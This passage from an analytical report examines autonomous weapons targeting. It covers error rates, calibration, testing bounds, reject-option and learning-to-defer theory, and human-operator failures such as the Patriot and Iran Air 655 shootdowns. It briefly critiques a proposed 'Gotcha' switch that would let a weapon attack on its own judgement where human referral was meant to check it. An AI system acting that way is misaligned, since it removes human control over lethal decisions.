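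Just Security goes further and says the drones identified and prioritised targets through onboard vision, although it agrees that operators selected the final targets. On the SBU's account, people chose the aircraft beforehand, so Spiderweb is mainly evidence about following a chosen target, and perhaps about recognising one. The conditions were also unusually favourable for recognition, since a parked bomber is very large, stationary and unlike anything else on an airfield.

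### Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that forces allied with Libya's government used in 2020. A United Nations panel reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news reports then announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

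Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out, however, that the panel's report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone while operating autonomously. A Verge article that Rešlová reprints adds that the drones may have had a connection during the attacks even if they did not need one. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so investigators would struggle to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

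Turkish officials and STM, the manufacturer, denied the account. EurAsian Times reports that STM's chief executive insisted that an operator presses a button to attack. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, says that Turkey could technically field the autonomous capability but never engages a target that it cannot "100%" determine. Both men had an interest in denying the account. STM's publicity had described onboard machine learning that could be effective against vehicles and people.

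The dispute may never be settled. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously would look exactly like one flown by a person. Wreckage and video can therefore show what a drone was capable of, but not whether a person or the drone made a particular choice.

### Missing numbers

No independent body appears to have published an error rate for the V2U, the Lancet or the Kargu-2. Calculating one would require counting the objects the software examined and how many it classified correctly, including those it rightly left alone, but reports from the war mostly describe strikes. UNN puts Russia's losses from Spiderweb at more than $7 billion, but this total doesn't separate aircraft that pilots hit from any that software hit after a drone lost its signal.

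Analysts also disagree about how far the technology has advanced. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target or retraining the software for a new environment, and that they generally need some communication with that operator. CSIS makes a stronger claim for the V2U, but describes Russia's overall achievement as "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy. The two views are compatible if the V2U is an exception, or if it works alone but often badly.

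### Reliability and predictability

Even a published error rate would not show how predictable a weapon is. The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon works as intended, and predictability as how well people can know what it will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. A landmine can be extremely reliable, since it explodes whenever enough weight presses on it, but its effects are unpredictable because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The same is true of munitions that seek out radars, such as the Harpy.

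Because neural networks are opaque, people may not know why a recogniser makes mistakes, and this further uncertainty matters when they divide decisions between rules and software. Suppose two recognisers are each wrong in 2% of cases, but one makes nearly all its mistakes on snow-covered vehicles, while the other makes them for no reason that anyone can find. People can write a rule that forbids the first recogniser to attack in snow, but no such rule would help with the second.

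### When confidence misleads

The ICRC asks what a confidence figure means in practice when a self-driving car's software identifies an object as "94% pedestrian". The figure is useful only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If well-calibrated software identifies 1,000 objects with 94% confidence, about 940 of those identifications will be correct.

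Calibration is different from skill. A classifier that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. Calibration also depends on the conditions of use as much as on the software, so it can fail when those conditions change, even if the software has no fault.

In the case of the aircraft over the strait, suppose the ship's software correctly flags 95% of attack drones and wrongly flags 2% of civil aircraft. Developers test it on 1,000 drones and 1,000 civil aircraft. It raises 950 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so about 98% of its alarms are correct, and the developers set the display to show 98% confidence. Over the strait, only one aircraft in 100 is an attack drone, so among 10,000 aircraft the software raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. The display still shows 98%, but only about 32% of alarms are correct.

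The developers could correct the figure if they knew the true mix of aircraft, but in war the mix is uncertain and may change within a day. Referring low-confidence cases to a human would also miss these errors, because the software assigns them high confidence.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. Many classifiers assign probabilities that must add up to 100% across the categories they have learned. A classifier trained only on "attack drone" and "civil aircraft", when given an image of a weather balloon, may therefore assign nearly 100% to one of those two. Dust, darkness or a new camera can have a similar effect on objects that the software recognised easily in training.

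An enemy can also deliberately create misleading conditions. The ICRC describes experiments in which small stickers made a system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle. Such tricks can be difficult because they have to work from different angles and distances, and one that fools a particular program may not fool another. But the ICRC expects the problem to be far worse in war than on a city street, because an army can assume that its enemy is constantly trying to fool its systems.

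Decoys require less ingenuity. If a dummy tank has the shape and heat of a real one, the software may be correct that it matches the target profile, but the weapon will still be wasted on a dummy. Disguise has the opposite effect, causing the software to miss real threats. Civilians are most at risk when an enemy uses ordinary vehicles as cover, because a developer who responds by widening the profile will include real civilian vehicles in it.

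### What a clean test record proves

Testing can put a limit on the error rate, although it takes more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

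The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, so the testers can claim a failure rate below about 1%, but not zero. To claim less than 0.1% they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and about 30,000 for less than 0.01%, but no finite number would support Demir's "100%". A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

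A weapon that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets would wrongly attack 50 of them if it examined 5,000 during a campaign. Missed targets and wrongful attacks need separate trials, because showing the weapon 300 real tanks measures how often it misses a tank but not how often it would attack a bus.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a drone flies over the same tank 300 times on one sunny afternoon, the results may all depend on that tank and that light, so the evidence is closer to one trial than to 300. The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so 300 trials without an error in a desert are little evidence of how reliable the machine would be in a forest in winter.

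The ICRC notes that testers also can't tell what share of the possible results they have seen. For self-driving cars, gathering enough evidence about rare situations might take millions or billions of kilometres of driving. Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but the designers have to know which situations matter and reproduce them faithfully, and a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of.

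### Software that changes after testing

All this assumes that the weapon in use runs the same software as the weapon in the trials. Developers of frozen software stop training it before launch, so the same input should keep producing the same classification. Conditions around the weapon can still change, but the trial results at least apply to the software it is running.

Adaptive software keeps learning during use. Its attraction is that it might adjust to a new kind of camouflage without waiting for an update. But if it completes 300 trials without error and then changes itself on the first day of a mission, nobody has tested the new version. An enemy who understands the process could also feed it misleading examples. The ICRC reported in 2019 that most civilian developers keep training and use apart because combining them leads to more errors, and gave the example of a chatbot that learned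 from its users and soon expressed extremist views. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, because they may use force in ways the user did not foresee.

Armies can also retrain software between missions and freeze it again before the next launch. CSIS describes Mushtra-E, a Kronshtadt product that automates this cycle. It collects images from the user's own drones, checks them, retrains the recognition software and sends the new version back. Using only trusted images makes it harder for an enemy to corrupt the training.

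Retraining software on the ground leaves time to test the new version, unlike letting it learn in flight. These tests are necessary because a network that has learned to recognise a new kind of camouflaged truck may have become worse at telling trucks from ambulances. Developers can count old trials towards the 3/*n* bound only if they repeat them on the new version. They also need fresh cases, because software can improve on familiar test images without improving on anything else. If both sides alter their vehicles every few weeks, an army may have to choose between properly tested software and software trained on the enemy's current vehicles.

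## How does a system choose which cases to send to a human?

Software that sometimes misclassifies targets is less dangerous if it sends a human the cases it would get wrong. It has to pick out those cases without having the right answers, so it must rely on signs such as its own confidence. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, at first for machines that read printed characters. Their theory also applies to the aircraft over the strait, which the ship's software refers to the operator if its confidence is intermediate.

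### The reject option

Most classifiers answer every input, but one with a *reject option* can decline and leave the case to someone else. Chow (1957) assigned penalties to errors, rejections and correct readings in a character-recognition system, and his later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out what engineers now call Chow's rule. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and a fixed amount *c* for a rejection. If the classifier's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − *q*. The classifier should therefore answer only if 1 − *q* is less than *c*, or equivalently if *q* is more than 1 − *c*.

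*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if its probability of being right is above 0.8. Cases at 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same because both are above the threshold. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) adds that the penalty for rejection should be under 0.5. Otherwise, with two classes, tossing a coin would have a lower expected penalty than rejecting.

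Chow's 1970 paper also shows how to calculate a classifier's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at different thresholds, without checking any of its answers. This would be useful in war, where nobody may ever find out what a destroyed vehicle was carrying. But the calculation works only if the classifier's probabilities are correct, and people don't know whether they are when a weapon is used in a new environment.

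Some designers set a limit instead of a penalty, which is called *selective classification*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe it as a limit on how often the classifier may decline to decide. Hendrickx and colleagues also cover the reverse, where designers fix a maximum error rate and the classifier decides as many cases as it can without exceeding it. Either way, designers trade accuracy against *coverage*, the share of cases the classifier decides itself.

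A limit on how many cases the software refers to a human suits an operator with little time. If the ship's sensors pick up 200 objects an hour and the operator can handle 20, the software can refer the 20 it classifies with the lowest confidence. But the limit stays the same when the cases get harder. On a foggy evening, 80 of the 200 objects might be ambiguous, and the software would have to settle 60 of them by itself.

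### Thresholds for attacking, holding fire and referring

The simple version of Chow's rule treats all errors alike, but a wrongful engagement and a missed threat can have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a target is both lawful and hostile. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful engagement, *M* the cost of a missed threat and *R* the cost of a referral, which covers the operator's time, the delay and the chance that the operator makes a mistake. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

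- attack: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- hold fire: *p* × *M*
- refer: *R*

The expected loss from attacking is no greater than that from referring if (1 − *p*)*W* ≤ *R*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*W*. The expected loss from holding fire is no greater than that from referring if *pM* ≤ *R*, or *p* ≤ *R*/*M*. Referring has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between these two thresholds.

Suppose *W* = 100 and *M* = 20. These numbers are purely illustrative, and only the ratios between the costs affect the result.

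| Cost of referral (*R*) | Hold fire if *p* is at most | Attack if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 16.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The referral band narrows from both sides as the referral penalty *R* rises. It vanishes when its two limits, *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*W*, meet at *R* = *WM*/(*W* + *M*), about 16.7 here. Above that value no case is worth referring, and the system attacks whenever *p* is at least *W*/(*W* + *M*), about 0.83.

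When referral costs more, the system therefore attacks on weaker evidence. Attacking an aircraft with *p* = 0.95 has an expected cost of 5, so at *R* = 2 the system refers it. If several other cases are already waiting for the operator, *R* might rise to 10, and the system then attacks the same aircraft on the same evidence. A higher *R* also makes the system ignore more probable threats. At *R* = 10 it holds fire, without referring the case, on an aircraft that is as likely as not to be an attack drone. A busy operator can thus lead to more mistaken attacks and more missed threats, even in cases that never reach the operator.

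A commander might dislike this and order the system never to attack below 0.98, however long the queue. That policy is coherent, but if there is nobody to refer a case to, a threshold of 0.98 minimises expected harm only when a wrongful engagement (*W*) is 49 times as bad as a missed threat (*M*). The original numbers made it only five times as bad, so the commander evidently doesn't accept them.

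### Putting a price on lives

Many people will object to these numbers because no one can weigh a fisherman's life against damage to a ship, and writing "100" and "20" makes a moral choice look like a measurement. The formula also raises a legal difficulty, because it treats distinction as one cost among several when it is a prohibition. Suppose *W* stays at 100, *M* is 900 because a missed threat would sink the ship with everyone aboard, and no operator can answer. Under the formula, the system would then attack whenever *p* is 0.10 or more, even if there is a 90% chance that the aircraft is something the system must not attack.

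The usual reply is that any threshold implies such weights, even if nobody writes them down. Under the cost model above, the ratio *W*/*M* equals the lower threshold divided by one minus the upper threshold. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.98 give 0.10/0.02, or 5. A policy that holds fire up to 0.05 and attacks from 0.90 gives 0.05/0.10, so it treats a wrongful engagement as half as bad as a missed threat. The people who chose those thresholds may not have intended this, and a lawyer or commander can calculate the ratio to check.

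The reply is right that designers still make the choice even if they avoid numbers. It doesn't show that any particular weights are correct, or that a software team is entitled to pick them. It also doesn't answer the legal point, although designers can address that separately by setting a minimum *p* that no value of *M* can lower. Arkin's ethical governor had a minimum of this kind.

Fixed costs are also crude. Hendrickx and colleagues note that researchers typically assume a constant cost of rejection, though in reality it may vary. *W* also varies, since wrongly attacking a full bus is worse than wrongly attacking an empty van. If the bus raises *W* to 1,000 while *R* stays at 2, the attack threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.998. But the software can apply that threshold only if it recognises that the vehicle might be a bus, and if the classifier has mistaken the bus for a troop carrier,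 its output may not reveal the error.

Referring a case to a human can change the standard for an attack as well as the evidence, because the operator may apply a different threshold from the machine's. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise, to model people and machines that classify targets together. It assigns a value to each of four outcomes (a correct identification, a false alarm, a correct dismissal and a miss) and gives the human and the machine separate decision thresholds because they may not value these outcomes alike. An operator once reprimanded for a wrongful engagement might hold fire when the identification is 97% likely to be correct, while an operator whose ship was recently hit might attack at 80%.

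### Will the human do better on this case?

Using a fixed *R* means treating the operator as equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result *learning to defer*. In their design, software either decides a case or passes it to a human, who may have information that the software lacks. Developers train the software to reduce the combined errors of software and human, so it should pass a case only if the human is likely to do better on it.

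Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects skin cancer. The program is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so the older reject rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should give its own answer despite its low confidence. With illnesses that the doctor knows well, it should pass on more cases than its confidence alone would suggest. Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected error is the same on every case.

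Mozannar and Sontag show that, if all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is to refer a case whenever the human is at least as likely as the machine to be right. A machine that is right 90% of the time on some type of image should therefore refer it to a person who is right 94% of the time, while one that is right only 60% of the time should keep the case if the person is right 55% of the time.

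The fishing boat in the strait shows how the two approaches differ. The software assigns a very high probability to its being a fishing boat, so Chow's rule, applied to that classification, would never refer it. A system trained by learning to defer could refer it, because the operator can radio the boat to help judge whether it is a threat. The system has to decide before there is any reply, but it can learn from past cases that operators tend to do well with small boats that are close enough to hail.

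Different costs for different errors can be added to the rule. Suppose that the operator would approve an attack on a share *a* of the targets that should not be attacked, and refuse one on a share *b* of the real threats. If the delay and effort of asking cost *k*, the expected cost of referral is

*k* + (1 − *p*)*aW* + *pbM*

With *W* = 100, *M* = 20 and *k* = 1, the system should send every case with *p* between about 0.39 and 0.97 to an operator who makes each error 10% of the time. If the operator makes each error 40% of the time, perhaps because the image is dark and blurred, the range shrinks to about 0.79 to 0.87. These figures are again only illustrative. At *p* = 0.90, the system refers the case to the better operator but attacks without asking the worse one. Learning to defer therefore moves decisions, including decisions to attack, to the machine when operators do badly, so it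 doesn't automatically favour human control.

### Training a system to defer

Mozannar and Sontag explain why a system can fail if it trains a classifier, separately estimates how often the human is right, and gives each case to whichever is more likely to be correct. In their example, the human is always right on one large group of cases, and the classifier is too simple to fit both that group and a smaller one. Trained on all the cases, it does badly on both groups. It could have done well on the small group if its training had focused there and left the large group to the human.

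Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the referral decision together by adding "defer" to the classifier's possible outputs. Each training example includes the true answer and the human's answer. Training always rewards the classifier for the true class, and also rewards "defer" when the human was right. The classifier thus learns to score "defer" highly on the kinds of case the human tends to get right. They tested this method on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. Madras and colleagues also used what they call "semi-synthetic" data, because real records of human decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

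Those records would be very hard to collect for a weapon. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but nobody may examine a destroyed vehicle behind enemy lines, and if an operator refuses an attack, the vehicle may drive away. An army could get the true answers from exercises, but operators in an exercise know that the targets are fake and that nobody will die, so they may approve attacks more readily than they would in war.

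Joint training can also leave the classifier weak on the cases where the human is strong, a drawback that matters more for weapons than for X-rays. This weakness is harmless while the human is available, but if the operator becomes unreachable, the system is left with a classifier that never learned to handle the cases it used to refer.

### Tired, busy and changing operators

Research since 2025 has mostly relaxed the assumption of a single human whose performance stays the same. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model an expert who gets worse as the workload grows. Their system uses both the case and the amount of work the expert has already done to decide when to ask for help, aiming to maximise accuracy within a limit on how often it may ask. They report that it beat earlier methods on several datasets and also worked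 with simulated experts whose fatigue followed patterns not seen in training. They model fatigue with curves based on psychological research, so the results depend on how well those curves describe real people.

On a warship, a system that accounts for operator fatigue would send fewer cases to the operator towards the end of a watch. That may be the most accurate way to use a tired person, but it means the machine makes more of the attack decisions at 4 a.m. than at midnight, even though nobody has changed the rules. The commander could instead replace the tired operator, which the software cannot do.

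*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have a queue of cases, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with experts whose performance changes over time, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) with human bias. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to systems that choose among several experts, who for the aircraft over the strait might be the operator, the commander and an intelligence analyst ashore. All of this work comes from general machine learning, and applying it to targeting would need evidence about operators in combat.

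*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) considers robots that act when an uncertainty score is below a threshold and defer to a human when it is above. The score only ranks the cases, so two measures of uncertainty that produce the same ranking will refer the same cases to a human if the robot is set to act on the same share of cases. The paper therefore proposes comparing measures by how often they lead to the same choice between acting and deferring. A developer who advertises a better measure of uncertainty for a weapon should have to show that it changes which cases reach the operator.

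### Triggers that ignore confidence

Some cases should go to an operator no matter how confident the software is. A tank that is almost certainly a lawful and hostile target (*p* close to 1) may be parked against a full apartment building. Under the thresholds above, the system would still fire the missile.

A policy can require the system to refer a case to a human whenever civilians are nearby. One version refers any case in which the sensors detect people within a set distance of the target, but this relies on the same kind of software that may have misjudged the target. A cruder version refers every case in a built-up area and needs only a map and the weapon's position.

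A trigger for *protected sites* also relies on a map. A map and a camera are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so the trigger can catch an error that the classifier makes with full confidence. Not every protected site should lead to a referral, though. For a working hospital, the pre-set rules may forbid the attack outright, so that a hurried operator cannot approve it.

An *unfamiliar object* needs a different kind of check. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a classifier to decline to classify an object. In *ambiguity rejection*, the object falls between classes the classifier has learned, such as a drone that looks much like a small plane. In *novelty rejection*, the object is unlike anything in the training data. Most standard classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, are suited only to ambiguity rejection. They learn what separates the classes but not what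 the training examples have in common, so they cannot flag the weather balloon as unfamiliar.

Developers can add a second model that learns the range of the training examples and rejects anything outside it. This filter can run before the classifier and works with existing classifiers. It also makes the reason for a referral easy to trace, whereas a single network that both classifies and rejects doesn't separate the reasons for each. Testing the filter is harder because, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, the test data must include examples that the filter should reject, and developers can't collect examples of objects they haven't thought of.

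A policy can also refer *a whole class of target* to an operator, as the invented ship does with small crewed boats. The most important class to consider is people. According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and apply force to human targets. A hybrid policy could reflect this by leaving the choice of every human target to an operator. The US directive doesn't require this. An autonomous defence designed to select people would need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but this approval would cover only the weapon itself and would not send individual cases to an operator.

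Limits on the mission can also trigger referral to a human. Under the US rule, a weapon that reaches such a limit must break off or obtain operator input, however well it has identified its target. In his annotations for CNAS, Scharre notes that the 2012 version covered only time, while the 2023 version adds a geographic limit and allows others. A drone that follows one of the scattered tanks out of its permitted area would therefore have to break off or obtain operator input, even if its identification of the tank is certain.

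*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a proposal for rules to control autonomous weapons, sorts cases by rules rather than by probability thresholds. The weapon attacks if people have approved that attack in advance, does not attack if the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid it, and invites an operator to carry out the attack in all other cases. This handles gaps in the rules cautiously, because a case that nobody foresaw goes to a person. But another rule in the same proposal, the "Gotcha" switch, lets a weapon learn from observation that a target is hostile and then start an attack. Under that rule, the weapon could act on its own judgement in a case that should have gone to an operator, even though referral was meant to check that judgement.

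Designers can combine triggers with an "or" rule, under which any one trigger is enough to refer a case. If four triggers each apply to 10% of cases, independently, together they refer about 34%. In a city, a trigger for nearby civilians might refer nearly everything, which in practice turns a hybrid policy into one that requires approval for each attack. This may well be the right result, but it needs enough operators. Otherwise the queue grows, and if the thresholds depend on the burden of referral, a longer queue will lead the machine to attack on weaker evidence wherever no trigger applies.

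### Why confident errors never reach the operator

If software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and puts *p* at 0.995, a rule based on confidence will not refer the case to an operator. Nor will it refer an attack drone that the software mistakes for a private plane, with *p* at 0.03, so the drone gets through. Operators cannot correct these mistakes, even if they are excellent at telling buses from troop carriers, because they never see the cases.

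*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the estimated probabilities are correct. In the earlier example of poor calibration, the ship's display showed 98% confidence although only about 32% of alarms were correct. With *R* = 2 the attack threshold is 0.98, so the system would fire at all of those aircraft. The expected cost of each attack would be about 68, compared with 2 for a referral.

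The same paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that using a single threshold means assuming the classifier's confidence is equally accurate everywhere, and that separate thresholds can allow for differences but require more data and computing. The ship could then have a stricter threshold for small aircraft than for missiles. This helps only if developers already know where the software is overconfident.

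A system can also look for signs of doubt that a single confidence figure doesn't show. Developers can train several classifiers and refer a case to a human when they disagree, or slightly rotate or alter an image and refer it when the answer changes. Hendrickx and colleagues describe both methods. These methods would probably catch some confident errors, but several networks that learned from the same photographs may all make the same mistake. If every photograph of a large vehicle on a dirt road showed a troop carrier, the networks may all classify the bus as one.

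Triggers that don't depend on classifier confidence are a better safeguard because they can use other information. If a bus is beside a school, map data can trigger a referral to a human even when every classifier is wrong about the bus, but on an empty road there may be nothing to trigger one.

If an army checks only the cases that its operators decided, its records will contain none of the errors the system made with confidence. Retraining on the checked cases could improve how the software handles difficult cases but leave the worst errors uncorrected. To find those errors, the army could refer a random sample of confident cases to operators, or have people review recordings of them after the mission, though a later review couldn't save anyone killed by mistake. The sample has to be large, because if 1% of the confident identifications are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 300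 for a 95% chance of finding even one error.

### Learned referral in fielded weapons

There appears to be no well-documented public example of a fielded weapon that has learned when to refer a case to its operator. This is weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because armed forces rarely publish how their software sorts cases. Public information about Aegis suggests that it uses fixed rules, and accounts of the V2U disagree about whether an operator can contact it at all.

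American policy may be moving towards systems in which this question matters more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. According to the story, the revision describes a current practice in which a human initiates actions and a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

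Even if a person approves every attack, software can still control which cases that person sees. A program that searches thousands of images and shows an analyst only the 50 most likely targets excludes the rest from human review, so its cutoff works as a referral policy even if nobody calls it one. This filtering can't cause a wrongful engagement by itself, because the analyst still has to approve any attack, but a real threat ranked 51st gets no human attention.

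## Do human operators decide the referred cases well?

Sending cases to an operator improves decisions only if the mistakes the operator corrects outweigh the ones the operator introduces. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 50 would be wrong. The operator refuses 40 of those 50, but also 100 of the 950 sound recommendations. With the earlier illustrative weights (100 for a wrongful engagement, 20 for a missed threat), the refusals prevent 4,000 units of harm and cause 2,000, so the review is worthwhile. It would have no net benefit if the operator refused 200 sound recommendations, and would only add delay if the operator approved all 1,000.

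### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. In an *error of commission*, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving an attack on a private plane because the display labels it a drone. In an *error of omission*, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert. A hybrid policy makes errors of omission more likely, because operators tend to concentrate on the cases the system refers to them.

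The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the two problems are distinct and that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. The same operator might trust the software too much about missiles and too little about small boats.

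Operators can also lose *situational awareness*, whatever their attitude to the machine. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines situational awareness as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. If the software tracks an aircraft for ten minutes before referring the decision to an operator, the operator joins the case near its end and may know the aircraft's label but not how it was assigned.

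### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died.

On 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic identification signal and got no reply. They believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

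The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the sequence, but the difference matters because a crew can ask a neighbouring unit a question in a minute but probably not in ten seconds.

Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent. Its identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached headquarters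 by radio through another battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on false alarms. An American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story.

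On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two Patriot batteries had misidentified his jet as an incoming Iraqi missile. Soldiers also broke standard launch procedures, but the investigation's public summary did not explain how they did so or why the batteries made the mistake. Public accounts also do not appear to state how long the crews had to decide. The agreement between the batteries may have looked like confirmation, but batteries with the same kind of software can easily make the same error.

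Hawley uses the term "automation bias" in discussing both shootdowns, and the general who commissioned his study complained of an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. But Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, since they did what the Army had taught them to do. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

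*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, rather than mainly from the technology. The Patriot cases only partly support this. The crews did over-rely on the software, but the broad criteria and the faulty identification equipment were ordinary technical failures. Better criteria might have saved the Tornado even with the same Patriot crew.

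### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which let crews set the system's behaviour in advance through doctrine statements. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

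The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public. Crowe had described an aircraft flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty found it was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, at 10,000 feet and climbing, and had stayed inside the corridor.

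The crew's recollections also differed from the ship's data. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the consoles showed the Mode III identification signal, which both civilian and military aircraft use. No console showed Mode II, the military signal, yet crew members remembered it. The crew called the aircraft seven times on emergency frequencies, four times on a military one and three times on a civilian one, and took its silence as a sign of aggression. They never tried the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner's pilots would have been most likely to answer. The crew had time for seven radio calls, so this decision took longer than the one in Kuwait.

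Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. This may be too strong, because a Mode III signal doesn't identify an airliner by itself. The consoles seem to have provided accurate data that the crew still had to interpret, and people who misread or misremember a display don't necessarily distrust it. Either way, the crew made the result worse, and requiring a person's approval did not protect the passengers.

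The problem with the radio calls could also arise with the fishing boat in the strait. Hailing the boat helps only if its crew can hear and understand the call. Otherwise the crew won't answer, and the operator may mistake their silence for evidence against the boat.

### When people and software see the same bad picture

A system that refers its least certain cases to the operator sends unusually difficult ones. The image may be blurred, the object distant, or the feature needed to decide the case hidden behind a wall. The operator often sees the same image as the software.

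An operator's overall accuracy can overstate their accuracy on the referred cases. Suppose an operator would judge 950 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the software refers the 100 most ambiguous. If 40 of the operator's 50 mistakes fall among those 100, accuracy on the referred cases is only 60%, though an army that measured the operator on all 1,000 would expect 95%.

Shared errors also weaken the safety that a second check appears to offer:

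chance that both are wrong = chance that the software is wrong × chance that the operator is also wrong in those cases

If the software and the operator are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the operator is wrong in 60% of the cases the software gets wrong, both are wrong in 3% of all cases, which is 12 times as many.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. A few hours earlier, American aircraft had attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who fired drones and missiles in reply. The ship's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

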